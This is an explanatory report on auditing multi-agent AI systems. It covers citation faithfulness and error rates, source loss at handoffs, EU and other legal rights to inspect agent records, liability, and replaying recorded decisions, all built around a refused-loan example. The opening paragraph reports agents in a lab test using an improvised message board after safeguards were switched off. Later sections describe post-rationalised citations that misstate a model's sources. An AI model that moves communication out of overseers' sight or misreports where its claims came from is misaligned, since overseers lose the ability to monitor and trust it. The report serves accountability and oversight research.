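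OpenAI says that the safeguards in its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. It had switched some of them off for the tests to measure what the models could do without restrictions. The claim is plausible, but Wijk and colleagues did not set out to check it, and detection would have helped only if someone had acted on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

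## What a cited source proves about an answer

A reader can check a citation without knowing anything about the model, unlike a chain of thought. But the check shows only what the cited document says. It doesn't show whether the agent used the document, which depends partly on how the system produced the citation.

### Three ways to produce a citation

Many systems first search a collection for text that resembles the user's question, then add the best matches to the model's prompt before it answers. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. A log can show that a document was in the prompt, but the model may still have answered from what it learned in training.

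The search can also return the wrong document. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, asked the legal research tool Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge. The tool cited a real case that another judge had decided, probably because the plaintiff's name was William Luther.

With retrieval alone, the reader cannot see which document supports which sentence. To show this, a developer can instruct or train the model to cite as it writes, typically by putting a document's number after each sentence. Ordinary software can confirm that the number refers to a document in the prompt. According to *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024), such a citation may reflect what the model used, but is not guaranteed to.

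The third method is to write the answer first and look for supporting text afterwards. Anthropic's research system does this with a separate citation agent. *A Survey of Large Language Models Attribution* (2023) describes a version called RARR, which also edits statements that the search does not support. The method works with any model. If the matching is accurate, the cited document supports the statement, but the citation cannot show where the statement came from. Wallat and colleagues call these citations unfaithful by design.

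*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared the second and third methods, mostly on one small model. On a set of open questions, the more advanced method of citing afterwards found 75% of the reference citations, compared with 37% for its counterpart that cited while writing. On a fact-checking set, citing while writing scored 94% for correctness but found only 27% of the reference citations. Citing afterwards scored about 75% on both measures.

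Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations after the answer is written for high-stakes uses. This makes sense for a reader who wants to verify facts, but this method reveals the least about how the system produced the answer. It also needs a second round of computing, as *C²-Cite* (2026) points out.

### Citation recall and precision

Researchers usually score citations with two measures, which *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024) defines for sentences:

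citation recall = statements that their citations fully support / all statements

citation precision = citations that help support their statement / all citations

Suppose the lender's decision agent had all the relevant figures and wrote a refusal letter of five sentences with citations.

| Sentence | Cited document | Support |
|---|---|---|
| You asked for €12,000 over three years, at €400 a month. | Loan application | Full |
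| Your income is €2,100 a month. | Bank statements | None, because they show €2,900 |
| You already repay €600 a month. | Credit register | Full |
| Repayments would be 48% of your income, above our 40% limit. | Lending policy | Partial, because it contains only the limit |
| You may apply again after six months. | None | None |

The citations fully support two of the five sentences, so recall is 40%. Three of the four citations give at least partial support, so precision is 75%. A scorer that ignored partial support would put precision at 50%. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023) reports that its automatic scorer gives lower precision than human judges do because it cannot detect partial support.

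The lender could improve both scores without correcting the error. The second sentence could cite the document agent's summary, which gives the income as €2,100. The fourth could cite the application, the register and the summary as well as the policy. Recall would rise to 80% and precision to 100%, but the income figure would still be wrong. The scores measure agreement with whatever the evaluator accepts as a source, so an evaluator should not accept another agent's summary as the final source for a fact about the applicant.

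### Correct and faithful citations

A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement. Wallat and colleagues call a correct citation faithful if the model also retrieved the document and the document causally influenced the statement.

For example, the policy agent might state the 40% limit and cite the lending policy. If the model had learned in training that lenders often use 40%, and then searched the policy for a matching line, the citation would be correct but unfaithful. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. The lender might notice only after it raised the limit to 45% and the agent kept applying 40%.

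They tested for post-rationalisation with Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model trained to answer from retrieved documents. They gave it real users' questions, each with five Wikipedia passages, and recorded its citations. They then added a short cited phrase from each answer, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a different passage and asked the question again. The added words contained no useful information, so they should not have led the model to cite that passage.

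When the researchers added the phrase to a random passage and it reappeared in the answer, the model cited that passage 12% of the time. The figure was 57% for passages the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55% for passages it had cited for something else.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) restates this result as a claim that up to 57% of citations in current systems are post-rationalised. The experiment does not support such a general claim. The 57% comes from one model and one kind of passage, and it measures how often planted words attracted a citation, not the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful.

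*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test on a model with 7 billion parameters and added a control without planted words. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about him. The researchers then copied four words of that answer into a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead, although the article was still in the prompt.

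This happened for 9% to 15% of cited sentences on three sets of questions about Wikipedia passages, and for 3% on a set based on other web text. The control mattered most for passages that the model had already cited elsewhere in its answer. The model cited all of these passages without the planting, so the fact that it cited 79% to 90% of them after the planting, under a loose count, doesn't show that the planting caused the citations.

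Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that developers had trained from the same model, mainly by rewarding correct final answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse on the web text. The study would probably have detected a change of seven percentage points, though not a much smaller one. A reward for correct answers does not depend on whether the model cites the passage it used.

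Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the planting test is ambiguous. After the planting, the passage contains the words of the claim, so the model may have just followed its instruction to answer from the passages. The test also shows how easily a citation can move, but it doesn't establish that the original citation was unfaithful, since the model may well have used the article about Ledger the first time.

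A more direct test is to remove the cited document and see whether the claim survives. *The Deterministic Horizon* defines a score for this:

score = probability of the claim with the document − probability without it

Suppose the policy agent states the 40% limit in 98 of 100 runs with the lending policy and in 70 of 100 runs without it. The score is 0.28, so the policy has some influence, but the agent usually states the limit without it. The score can also be too low if a second document contains the same limit, because removing either document might change nothing even if the agent had used both.

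### How often citations fail

In a 2024 study, Magesh and colleagues put 202 legal questions to three commercial research tools that used retrieval. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions. The best of them, Lexis+ AI, answered 65% accurately. Its maker had advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, which was true at most in the sense that the links led to real documents.

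Later evaluations cover research agents that search the web and write long reports. *DeepResearch Bench* tested them on 100 research tasks. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that the share of citations that supported their claim ranged from 78% for OpenAI's research agent to 94% for Claude with web search. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Mao and colleagues, 2025) found citation accuracy of 40% to 80% across the systems it audited.

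*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 130 research queries. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims that cited them. A reader who only glanced at the sources would therefore think the report was much better supported than it was.

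They also varied how many tool calls, such as searches, two of the models could make. More research made the citations less reliable:

| Maximum tool calls | Claims supported, GPT-5.4 | Claims supported, Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models have difficulty keeping facts from many sources separate. A language model judged whether each cited page supported the claim, and people reviewed only 50 to 100 of its judgments. It marked a claim as unsupported if the page contradicted it, did not mention it or left the matter uncertain, so an unsupported claim is not necessarily false. The method also applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage, so some claims may have been checked against a source that was not meant to support them.

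These percentages are not directly comparable, because the evaluations used different tasks, judges and definitions of a claim. None of the evaluations covered the strongest models of autumn 2026. In each one, though, systems differed widely in how often their sources supported their claims. A regulator therefore has little reason to skip checking an agent's sources just because the supplier says it cites them.

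### How handoffs lose sources

In a multi-agent system, the agent that writes the final text may never have seen the original documents. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studied this in three open-source research systems. Typically, searchers condense web pages, researchers turn the results into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the report. On 20 research tasks, citation recall was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit.

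They compared sampled sentences with the material that the agent had received, and sorted the mistakes into four types:

- In a hallucination, the material does not support the sentence.
- In uncited input reliance, the sentence depends on material that arrived without a citation.
- In an uncited output, the material had citations, but the agent dropped them all.
- With insufficient citations, the agent kept some of the citations it needed and dropped others.

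The results for AI-Q show that condensing several documents at once is much riskier than taking an extract from one:

| Agent and output | Sampled outputs with a mistake |
|---|---|
| Searcher, extracts from single pages | 3.8% |
| Searcher, summaries of several pages | 62.0% |
| Researcher, notes | 70.8% |
| Orchestrator, report | 30.9% |

Hirsch and colleagues also traced errors in AI-Q's final reports and attributed 84.7% of them to the orchestrator. About 70% of the orchestrator's errors concerned citations, and the rest were hallucinations. However, the tracing works backwards from the report and stops at the first agent it finds that made a mistake. If a researcher agent and the orchestrator both made mistakes, this method attributes the error to the orchestrator, whereas the earliest-error rule used in failure attribution would attribute it to the researcher.

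In MS-Agent, the final report sometimes cited an intermediate agent's notes instead of a source document. A refusal letter that cites the document agent's summary has the same fault.

Two simple changes to AI-Q seemed to help. On 50 tasks, precision rose from 88% to 94% when the orchestrator received the original extracts instead of the researchers' notes, and to 91% when it was told not to use uncited information. Recall rose from about 65% to 70% with either change, but this gain is uncertain because the recall estimates have standard errors of three to four points. The quality of the reports stayed about the same.

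An automated judge did most of this labelling. On 50 sentences that people also labelled, its label matched theirs 76% of the time.

### Keeping the source with the claim

A system could prevent such losses by attaching a record to each claim and passing it on at every handoff. For the applicant's income, the record could contain:

- the claim, a monthly income of €2,100
- the deposits that add up to it, with their places in the bank statements
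- the €800 that the document agent excluded as transfers
- a note that the exclusion was the agent's own judgment, with no document to support it
- the agents that had passed the claim on

The third and fourth items matter most. A record that listed only supporting evidence would look correct, because the included deposits add up to €2,100. With the full record, the policy agent or an employee could have questioned the exclusion before the lender refused the loan.

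Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested whether claims keep their meaning better when each agent also receives a record of the claim's source, evidence, support status and history. They took claims that Wikipedia neither supported nor contradicted and had five agents summarise each one in turn. When the agents ran on different models and passed on only text, 31% of the claims kept their meaning to the end. With the record, 96% did. When all five agents ran on the same model, the record raised the share from 63% to 97%.

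The improvement is large, but its cause is unclear. The agents with records also worked in a structured format, which may have encouraged them to copy the claim instead of rewriting it. Cao and Dou did not test the parts of the record separately, and their models had at most about 8 billion parameters. The records also preserve false claims just as well as true ones, because nothing in the system checks whether a claim is true.

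The models also did not always preserve the records. At the weakest stage of the mixed chain, only 64.6% of the outputs kept the record complete. The next agent kept 99.9% of what it received, but that does not mean it restored what had already been lost. Ordinary software could store the records where no model can alter them, but it would still have to match records to sentences after an agent has merged or reworded several claims. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes reliable tracing of this kind over long runs as an open problem.

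Records also take up space in the prompt. At 200 tokens per record, five claims about the loan would add only 1,000 tokens to a handoff, but a research report with 300 claims would need 60,000, almost a third of the working text that Anthropic's research system allowed. In the lending case, privacy is again the bigger problem, because two more companies would see details of the applicant's deposits. The record could contain references to the statements instead, but the policy agent would then need access to check them.

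Checking whether sources support an answer also takes time. In Hirsch and colleagues' study, people took about ten minutes to compare a sentence with the material behind it. *DeepResearch Bench* (2025) found that one Google research agent produced an average of 111 supported citations per report. At ten minutes each, checking the supported citations in one such report would take more than 18 hours.

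### What a regulator can infer

A regulator who finds the claim in the cited document knows that the document supports it, regardless of what happened inside the model. This is enough to verify the 40% limit if the document is the version that was in force at the time. To verify the income figure, the regulator has to follow the citation back to the bank statements, because the document agent's summary would repeat the error.

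An answer can cite original documents correctly and still leave out evidence against its conclusion. The letter could cite three real deposits and omit a fourth. A regulator can discover the omission only by checking documents the letter does not cite, or a record of what the agent excluded.

Correct citations also don't show why the decision agent refused an applicant. An agent that tended to refuse applicants from a particular district could still write a letter about income and repayments in which every citation was correct. The letter would show that the lender had a valid ground for refusal, but not that the agent refused the applicant on that ground. Rerunning the agent with a cited document removed or changed would show whether the document affected the decision, though not whether the district did too.

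An incorrect citation can be more useful to the applicant than a correct one. If the letter cites her bank statements for an income of €2,100 and they show €2,900, the mismatch is enough reason for the lender to reconsider.

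## What the law lets regulators inspect

A record is of little use to someone who has no legal right to see it. The applicant who was refused a loan can request less information than a regulator can, and a regulator with authority over the lender may have no authority over the company that built the underlying model.

If the lender is in the European Union, two laws matter most. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed the use of personal data since May 2018. The AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those intended to assess a person's creditworthiness. Most of these duties do not apply yet.

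### An explanation for the applicant

The GDPR gives people extra rights when software alone makes a decision that significantly affects them, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application, an example the regulation itself uses. An applicant refused this way can ask the lender for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The leading case on this phrase is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The information it sent her showed that her credit standing was very good, which contradicted the refusal.

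An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought the woman who had been scored should receive the data used, the mathematical formula and the value assigned to her for each factor. To let her check these, the company would also have to list scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The CJEU did not adopt this list. It held that she had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The complexity of the system does not excuse a company from explaining it. The Court added that it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

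A lender therefore cannot refuse to explain a decision by saying that language models are inherently opaque. It also cannot send the applicant a complete trace instead of an explanation, even if the trace would be useful to an auditor.

The Court's suggestion about different data would not expose the error in the case of the refused loan. The lender could truthfully tell the applicant that lower repayments would have changed the decision, and the applicant would still not learn that the income figure was wrong.

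Her right to obtain a copy of her personal data is more useful. The CJEU treats this right as a way to check that the data are correct, and the right extends to a credit profile that a company has generated itself. In the loan case, it should cover the income figure in the document agent's summary. The applicant would see €2,100, know it was wrong and ask the lender to correct it.

The "actually applied" requirement is less clear when the procedure is a language model. The lender can state exactly how it compared repayments with 40% of income, but not how the document agent classified the deposits, and the agent's chain of thought may not give the real reasons. The lender could truthfully say that a language model sorted the deposits and list the ones the model left out. The judgment concerned a credit score, so it does not settle whether that explanation would be enough.

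Adding an employee to the process might not remove these rights. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes an earlier judgment, SCHUFA, under which an outside company's credit score could itself count as the automated decision if the business using the score "draws strongly" on it. By analogy, the policy agent's "affordability, fail" result might count as the decision if an employee nearly always followed it.

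### Trade secrets and the authority's powers

Austrian law generally excluded access where it would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow this. According to the court's own summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company that regards part of the explanation as secret must instead give that part to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies to other people's personal data.

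This arrangement suits the earlier example of an agent that excludes deposits from anyone with the applicant's surname. The authority could read that rule and let the lender tell the applicant only which deposits the agent had excluded.

Data protection authorities can also investigate without waiting for a dispute about secrecy. The GDPR lets them obtain all the personal data and other information they need for their tasks from the controller, which decides why and how to use the data, and from any processor that handles the data on the controller's behalf. If the three suppliers act as the lender's processors, the authority can question each directly.

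The lender also has some rights over its suppliers. Under Article 28 of the GDPR, its contract with a processor must provide for audits and for help in answering people's requests about their data. This applies to the document agent's supplier, which processes the bank statements.

These powers could cover stored messages, tool calls and even a chain of thought about the applicant, if the authority needs them. But an authority can obtain only text that someone kept, and the GDPR does not list events that an agent must record.

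### Records under the AI Act

The AI Act comes closer to prescribing records. It divides most duties between two kinds of organisation, providers and deployers, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority.

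| Article | Who has the duty | What the duty is |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 13 | Provider | Make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output, and supply instructions |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control, for at least six months |
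| 26 | Deployer | Assign competent people to oversee the system; keep the logs under its control, for at least six months; tell people that it uses the system in decisions about them; cooperate with authorities |

These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed fields, such as credit assessment. For AI covered by other EU product legislation, they apply from 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*.

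The Act's transitional rules generally exempt high-risk systems that were in use before the start date, unless their design later changes significantly. A lender that installs its three agents in 2026 and never significantly changes their design might never be subject to these articles.

The European Commission's text of *Article 12* lists three purposes for the logs: identifying risks and substantial modifications, helping the provider monitor the system after its sale, and helping the deployer monitor its operation. Explaining a decision to the person affected is not one of them.

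The EU AI Act does not list the fields that a credit system must record. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* says that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to log. The Act sets a minimum list only for certain biometric identification systems, whose logs must cover the period of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

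The last field resembles the approval field that the lender's log lacked. The Act requires such a field for biometric matches but lets lenders choose their own fields. A log without the text extracted from the bank statements might comply, even though no one could use it to check the €2,100.

Six months is also a short time for a dispute. An applicant who first sought advice after seven months might find that the supplier had lawfully deleted its logs. The Commission's text of *Article 26* has a separate rule for regulated financial institutions, which must keep the logs with the documentation that financial services law requires. They may have to keep them for longer, but the rule applies to the lender and not to a software company that supplies it.

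Articles 19 and 26 cover only logs under the company's control. The lender has the summary and the later messages, while the document agent's supplier has the extraction calls. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* adds that many mid-sized companies have retention policies but cannot prove that the policies cover the relevant AI systems or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

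Authorities can request more information than the applicant can. Article 21 requires providers to give authorities, on a reasoned request, the logs that the providers control. Article 74 gives authorities access to a high-risk system's documentation and datasets, and to its source code if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. For a regulated lender, the authority is normally the national financial supervisor. A language model's decisions depend mostly on its parameters, so reading its source code doesn't explain them.

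### Information for the lender and human oversight

Article 13 is meant to help the lender. RGPD's *Article 13* reproduces the requirement that instructions for use be "concise, complete, correct and clear". Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe how the system performs for the specific groups of people the deployer will use it on. If the document agent often misreads irregular incomes, the lender could see this in a separate error rate for self-employed applicants.

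The instructions need not explain each output. The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* identifies points in the article where explanation techniques can help, but the article does not prescribe one. A supplier could comply by describing the agent's limits and how to read its summary, without tracing any computation inside the model.

Article 14 requires the provider to make human oversight possible, and the deployer has to assign people with the competence, training and authority to do it. Neither duty requires a person to approve every refusal. The law firm CMS thinks agents' independence may make them hard to monitor effectively.

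It is hard for an inspector to tell real oversight from oversight that exists only on paper. IAPP would look for a named reviewer with authority to decide, a stated trigger for intervening, a route for escalating problems, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. In the lender's case, this evidence might show that an employee could stop a refusal, but it would not show whether the lender penalised employees who did. That is why personnel records matter in the nH Predict case.

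### The AI Act's own right to an explanation

Article 86 gives an applicant a second route to an explanation. According to the Commission's text of *Article 86*, she can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision rests on the output of a listed high-risk system and has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

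The Article 86 right applies only where EU law does not already provide it elsewhere. AlgoSoc argues that the GDPR may therefore limit its practical effect. In the refused loan, where no person was involved, the applicant would rely mainly on the GDPR. Article 86 would matter more if an employee had genuinely considered the agents' findings before refusing, because the decision would then no longer be solely automated.

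The start date of the right in Article 86 is open to dispute. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the postponement as covering the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives its date as 2 August 2026. On that reading, the right already exists. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are postponed. A lender could therefore argue that nobody can use the right before December 2027.

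*Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer federation BEUC, argues that explanations must allow consumers to challenge decisions effectively. "The policy agent reported that you failed the affordability test" would describe the system's role and the main element of the refusal, but it would not help the applicant find the error unless it also included the income figure.

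### The models underneath the agents

The lender's suppliers may have built their agents on a general-purpose model rented from a large developer. The AI Act has separate rules for these models. The strictest apply to the most advanced models, whose developers must assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms.

Developers have had these duties since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. According to its notice *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Commission can request information and access to a model for evaluation, require measures to reduce risks, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

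The EU's AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions and use these powers if discussions fail. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the Omnibus also expanded the Office's enforcement role.

Model access is the EU power that brings regulators closest to a model's internal numbers. Article 92 lets the Commission seek access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, to assess the developer's compliance or investigate systemic risks. An applicant could not use this power to learn why one model misread her bank statements, and it might not cover a small specialised model.

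The Commission says that most of the relevant developers have signed a code of practice on how to meet their duties. The 2025 position paper signed by around forty researchers asked developers to evaluate and report the monitorability of chains of thought. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, writes that the code turns this request into a filing to the AI Office.

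The Office could learn from such a filing how monitorability had changed between models, a question that GPT-6 Astra has made pressing. But the filing would contain only results about a model in general, so neither the Office nor the lender would receive the reasoning that the document agent wrote about a particular applicant.

### Credit rules in other countries

In the United States, applicants refused credit have had a right to specific reasons since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, the lender must give the principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. The lender cannot say only that the applicant failed its internal standards.

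In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau applied this duty to complex algorithms, taking the position that a lender cannot excuse a vague answer by saying that its technology is too opaque to understand. The circular only interpreted existing law. The duty to give reasons comes from the statute and Regulation B, so it does not depend on the circular's status.

American law might still not expose the error in the refused loan. Regulation B's sample notice lists "excessive obligations in relation to income" as a standard reason, and the applicant's letter gives almost the same one. The letter's reason is specific and accurately reflects what the policy agent considered, but it does not include the income figure.

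Canada relies on supervision through Guideline E-23, which sets out how the country's banking and insurance supervisor expects institutions to manage the risks of their models, including AI. It takes effect on 1 May 2027. *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how* (Friesen, 2026) reported in July that banks and insurers had less than a year to prove to regulators how their AI makes decisions. The supervisor can question an institution about this, but a guideline of this kind does not give a customer who was turned down a right to the answer.

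Singapore's IMDA has gone further on agents specifically, but its governance framework is only guidance. It describes what a regulator considers good practice and gives the regulator no new power to inspect a trace.

### How far the EU rules reach

The EU rules reach the six layers of the refused loan to different degrees.

| Layer | Main legal route | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Internal numbers | The Commission's access to advanced models | A duty to record or interpret the numbers |
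| Written reasoning | A data protection authority's request | A duty to keep the text |
| Messages between agents | The applicant's access to her data; logs from December 2027 | A list of fields for credit systems |
| Tool calls | A data protection authority's request; logs from December 2027 | A list of fields for credit systems |
| Sources used | The applicant's access to her data; an authority's request for the lending policy | A duty to link each statement to its source |
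| The lender's own decisions | The explanation of the procedure, including the 40% cap | A right for the applicant to learn why the lender chose the cap |

None of these rules requires a company to record a model's internal computation or preserve its chain of thought. An authority might obtain either in a particular investigation, but a supplier would not break these rules merely because it never stored the chain of thought or never received it from the model's developer.

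The law gives more access at the layers where the loan went wrong. The applicant can already demand her data, and an authority can demand the summary and the statements from the companies that hold them. But they cannot count on a record complete enough to connect the summary to the statements.

### When several companies supply the agents

The AI Act's definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse includes uses that result from interaction with other AI systems. But the Act assigns duties to each system separately, and in the refused loan case it is not obvious where one system ends and the next begins.

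The Act classifies these systems by intended purpose, meaning the use the provider specifies. The policy agent's supplier presumably sells it for lending, so it is probably high-risk. The document agent might be a general product that reads statements, invoices and receipts for any office. Its supplier could argue that the product is not high-risk and is therefore exempt from the logging duties.

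The lender might then count as the provider of the combined system, since it assembled the agents and put them into service for its own use. It would have to ensure the whole system could record events. Article 25 would require a written agreement with the suppliers on the information and technical access the lender needed to comply.

The lender can negotiate such an agreement because it knows its suppliers. An orchestrator that chooses agents while a task is running may involve a company the lender has no contract with. Even if all the companies kept proper logs, the articles on logging do not require them to use the same case number or synchronise their clocks.

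Anita Srinivasan argues on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog that liability law has a similar problem. California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law has no rule for dividing responsibility when agents from three companies cause harm together.

Older doctrines do not fit multi-agent systems well either. Rules on defective components assume that a manufacturer chose the parts in advance, and rules on employers' liability for employees assume that someone authorised the action. Courts can hold several wrongdoers jointly liable, but they need evidence of what each contributed, and Srinivasan describes interactions between agents as typically "opaque, unlogged, and difficult to reconstruct".

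She proposes three measures:

- A mandatory log at every handoff, showing which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who developed it.
- A standard identity for each agent that links it verifiably to its developer.
- Rules for dividing liability, such as joint liability, shares based on fault, or a presumption that the orchestrator's developer is mainly responsible.

Some of the technology for inspecting multi-agent systems already exists. The OpenTelemetry project has published conventions for recording agents' actions and tool calls, and protocols such as Agent2Agent define how agents communicate across companies. In February 2026, NIST, the US standards institute, announced an initiative with agent identity as a research priority. In Srinivasan's view, what is missing is a legal requirement to use such tools.

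The proposal would have helped in investigating the refused loan. The log would have included the supplier's name and shown that the €2,100 first appeared in the document agent's output. An investigator would have known where to begin without first obtaining three private traces.

The handoff log would not show that the figure was wrong, because the error happened before the first handoff. The applicant supplied the bank statements, and a record of the agent's instructions and output need not include them. A log without those inputs would have much the same weakness as the output-only logs that Chen and colleagues tested.

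Requiring logs to include the inputs as well would fill this gap but create a privacy problem, because a year of bank statements could end up in a log that several companies can read. The law could instead require the log to include a hash of each document and let the company that already holds the document keep the only copy. Investigators would then depend on that company to preserve the document, so the law would also have to set a retention period.

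Companies might also avoid the duty by calling their agents tools. An orchestrator can call a specialised agent in much the same way as a tool, so the document agent's supplier could market it as a text-extraction tool and say that no handoff between agents had occurred. A duty that applied whenever one company's software passed a result to another's would be harder to avoid, but it would also cover a great deal of ordinary software, such as the credit register.

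The delay from recording is a weaker objection, since the prototypes added only milliseconds to each action. Agreeing on a format is harder while the standards are still developing. Legislators could specify what facts a log must contain and leave the format to standards bodies, although the companies would then have to agree on one before their logs could be combined.

The presumption about the orchestrator's developer may apply to a company that has done nothing wrong, and large companies might respond by using only their own agents, which would shut out smaller suppliers. The argument for the presumption is that this developer is often the company best placed to refuse work from agents that keep no records. The presumption would not settle who should compensate the applicant in the refused loan example, because the lender fixed the sequence itself and there is no orchestrator.

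## How a regulator can test an explanation

A regulator can test an explanation only if it makes claims that could be false and the regulator has the means to check them. Suppose the lender gives the regulator two accounts of the refused loan. The first says that the agents carefully considered the applicant's circumstances and concluded that more borrowing could strain her finances. No document could contradict this. The second says that her income is €2,100 a month, that the document agent excluded €800 as transfers, and that repayments would be 48% of income against a cap of 40%. The second account is more useful because anyone with the bank statements can see that it is wrong.

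Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that cost nothing to send and that nobody can check. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, propose that agents instead attach a few checkable claims to each proposal, along with a short text, and that the receiving agent audits some of them at random. A false claim gains its sender V if it succeeds and costs L if an audit exposes it. Leaving aside the cost of writing the claims, lying does not pay if the probability of detection, p, is high enough:

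p ≥ V / (V + L)

If a supplier could save €10,000 by hiding a fault and would lose €190,000 if caught, a 5% chance of detection would be enough to deter it. Such a penalty deters only deliberate misreporting. The document agent's supplier did not know about the missing €800, so no penalty would have made it report the error.

Bańka and Chudziak tested the idea with one agent as a trader and another as a risk manager. For proposals close to the risk limit, approvals fell sharply when the trader sent no checkable claims. This was largely because the experiment's rules required the risk manager to reject unclear proposals without such claims. Bad approvals stayed rare at every level of auditing, so the experiment also provides little evidence about how much auditing a regulator needs.

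### Rerunning a recorded case

If the record includes everything the agents received, the regulator can run the agents again and see whether they still refuse the loan. An exact match would be good evidence that the recorded model produced the recorded text. But a model often gives different outputs for the same prompt.

Some of this variation is deliberate. A setting called temperature controls how much randomness the software uses when it picks a token. At a temperature of zero, it always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same text. In practice it often does not, and Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an engineering article from September 2025, explains why.

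Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,230, it rounds 1,234 down to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two fours first and then adds the 8 to 1,230, it rounds 1,238 up to 1,240.

Thinking Machines found that the main cause is variation in the set of requests a server receives. Many engineers had blamed processors that work in parallel and finish in an unpredictable order, but a server that receives exactly the same set of requests produces the same results. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. The software splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes, which changes the rounding. These tiny differences can change which of two almost equally probable tokens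 ranks first, and the rest of the text then continues from a different word. An applicant's result could therefore depend on how many other people were using the server at the time.

Engineers asked a large open model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at zero temperature and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After they rewrote the relevant operations to add numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

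The change made the system slower. On a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first repeatable version and 42 seconds with an improved one. The improved version took about 60% longer than ordinary software, though the engineers had not tried hard to optimise it. This kind of unpredictability can be avoided, as Kroll had argued, with a measured loss of speed.

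Several other obstacles to an exact replay remain:

- A different processor or software version can round differently.
- The supplier may have updated or withdrawn the model since the decision.
- Websites and credit registers change. Stored tool results help only while the agent makes the same requests as before.
- Other agents may reply differently or in a different order. The regulator can replace them with their recorded messages and rerun one agent at a time, which is easy for the lender's fixed sequence and much harder for a swarm.

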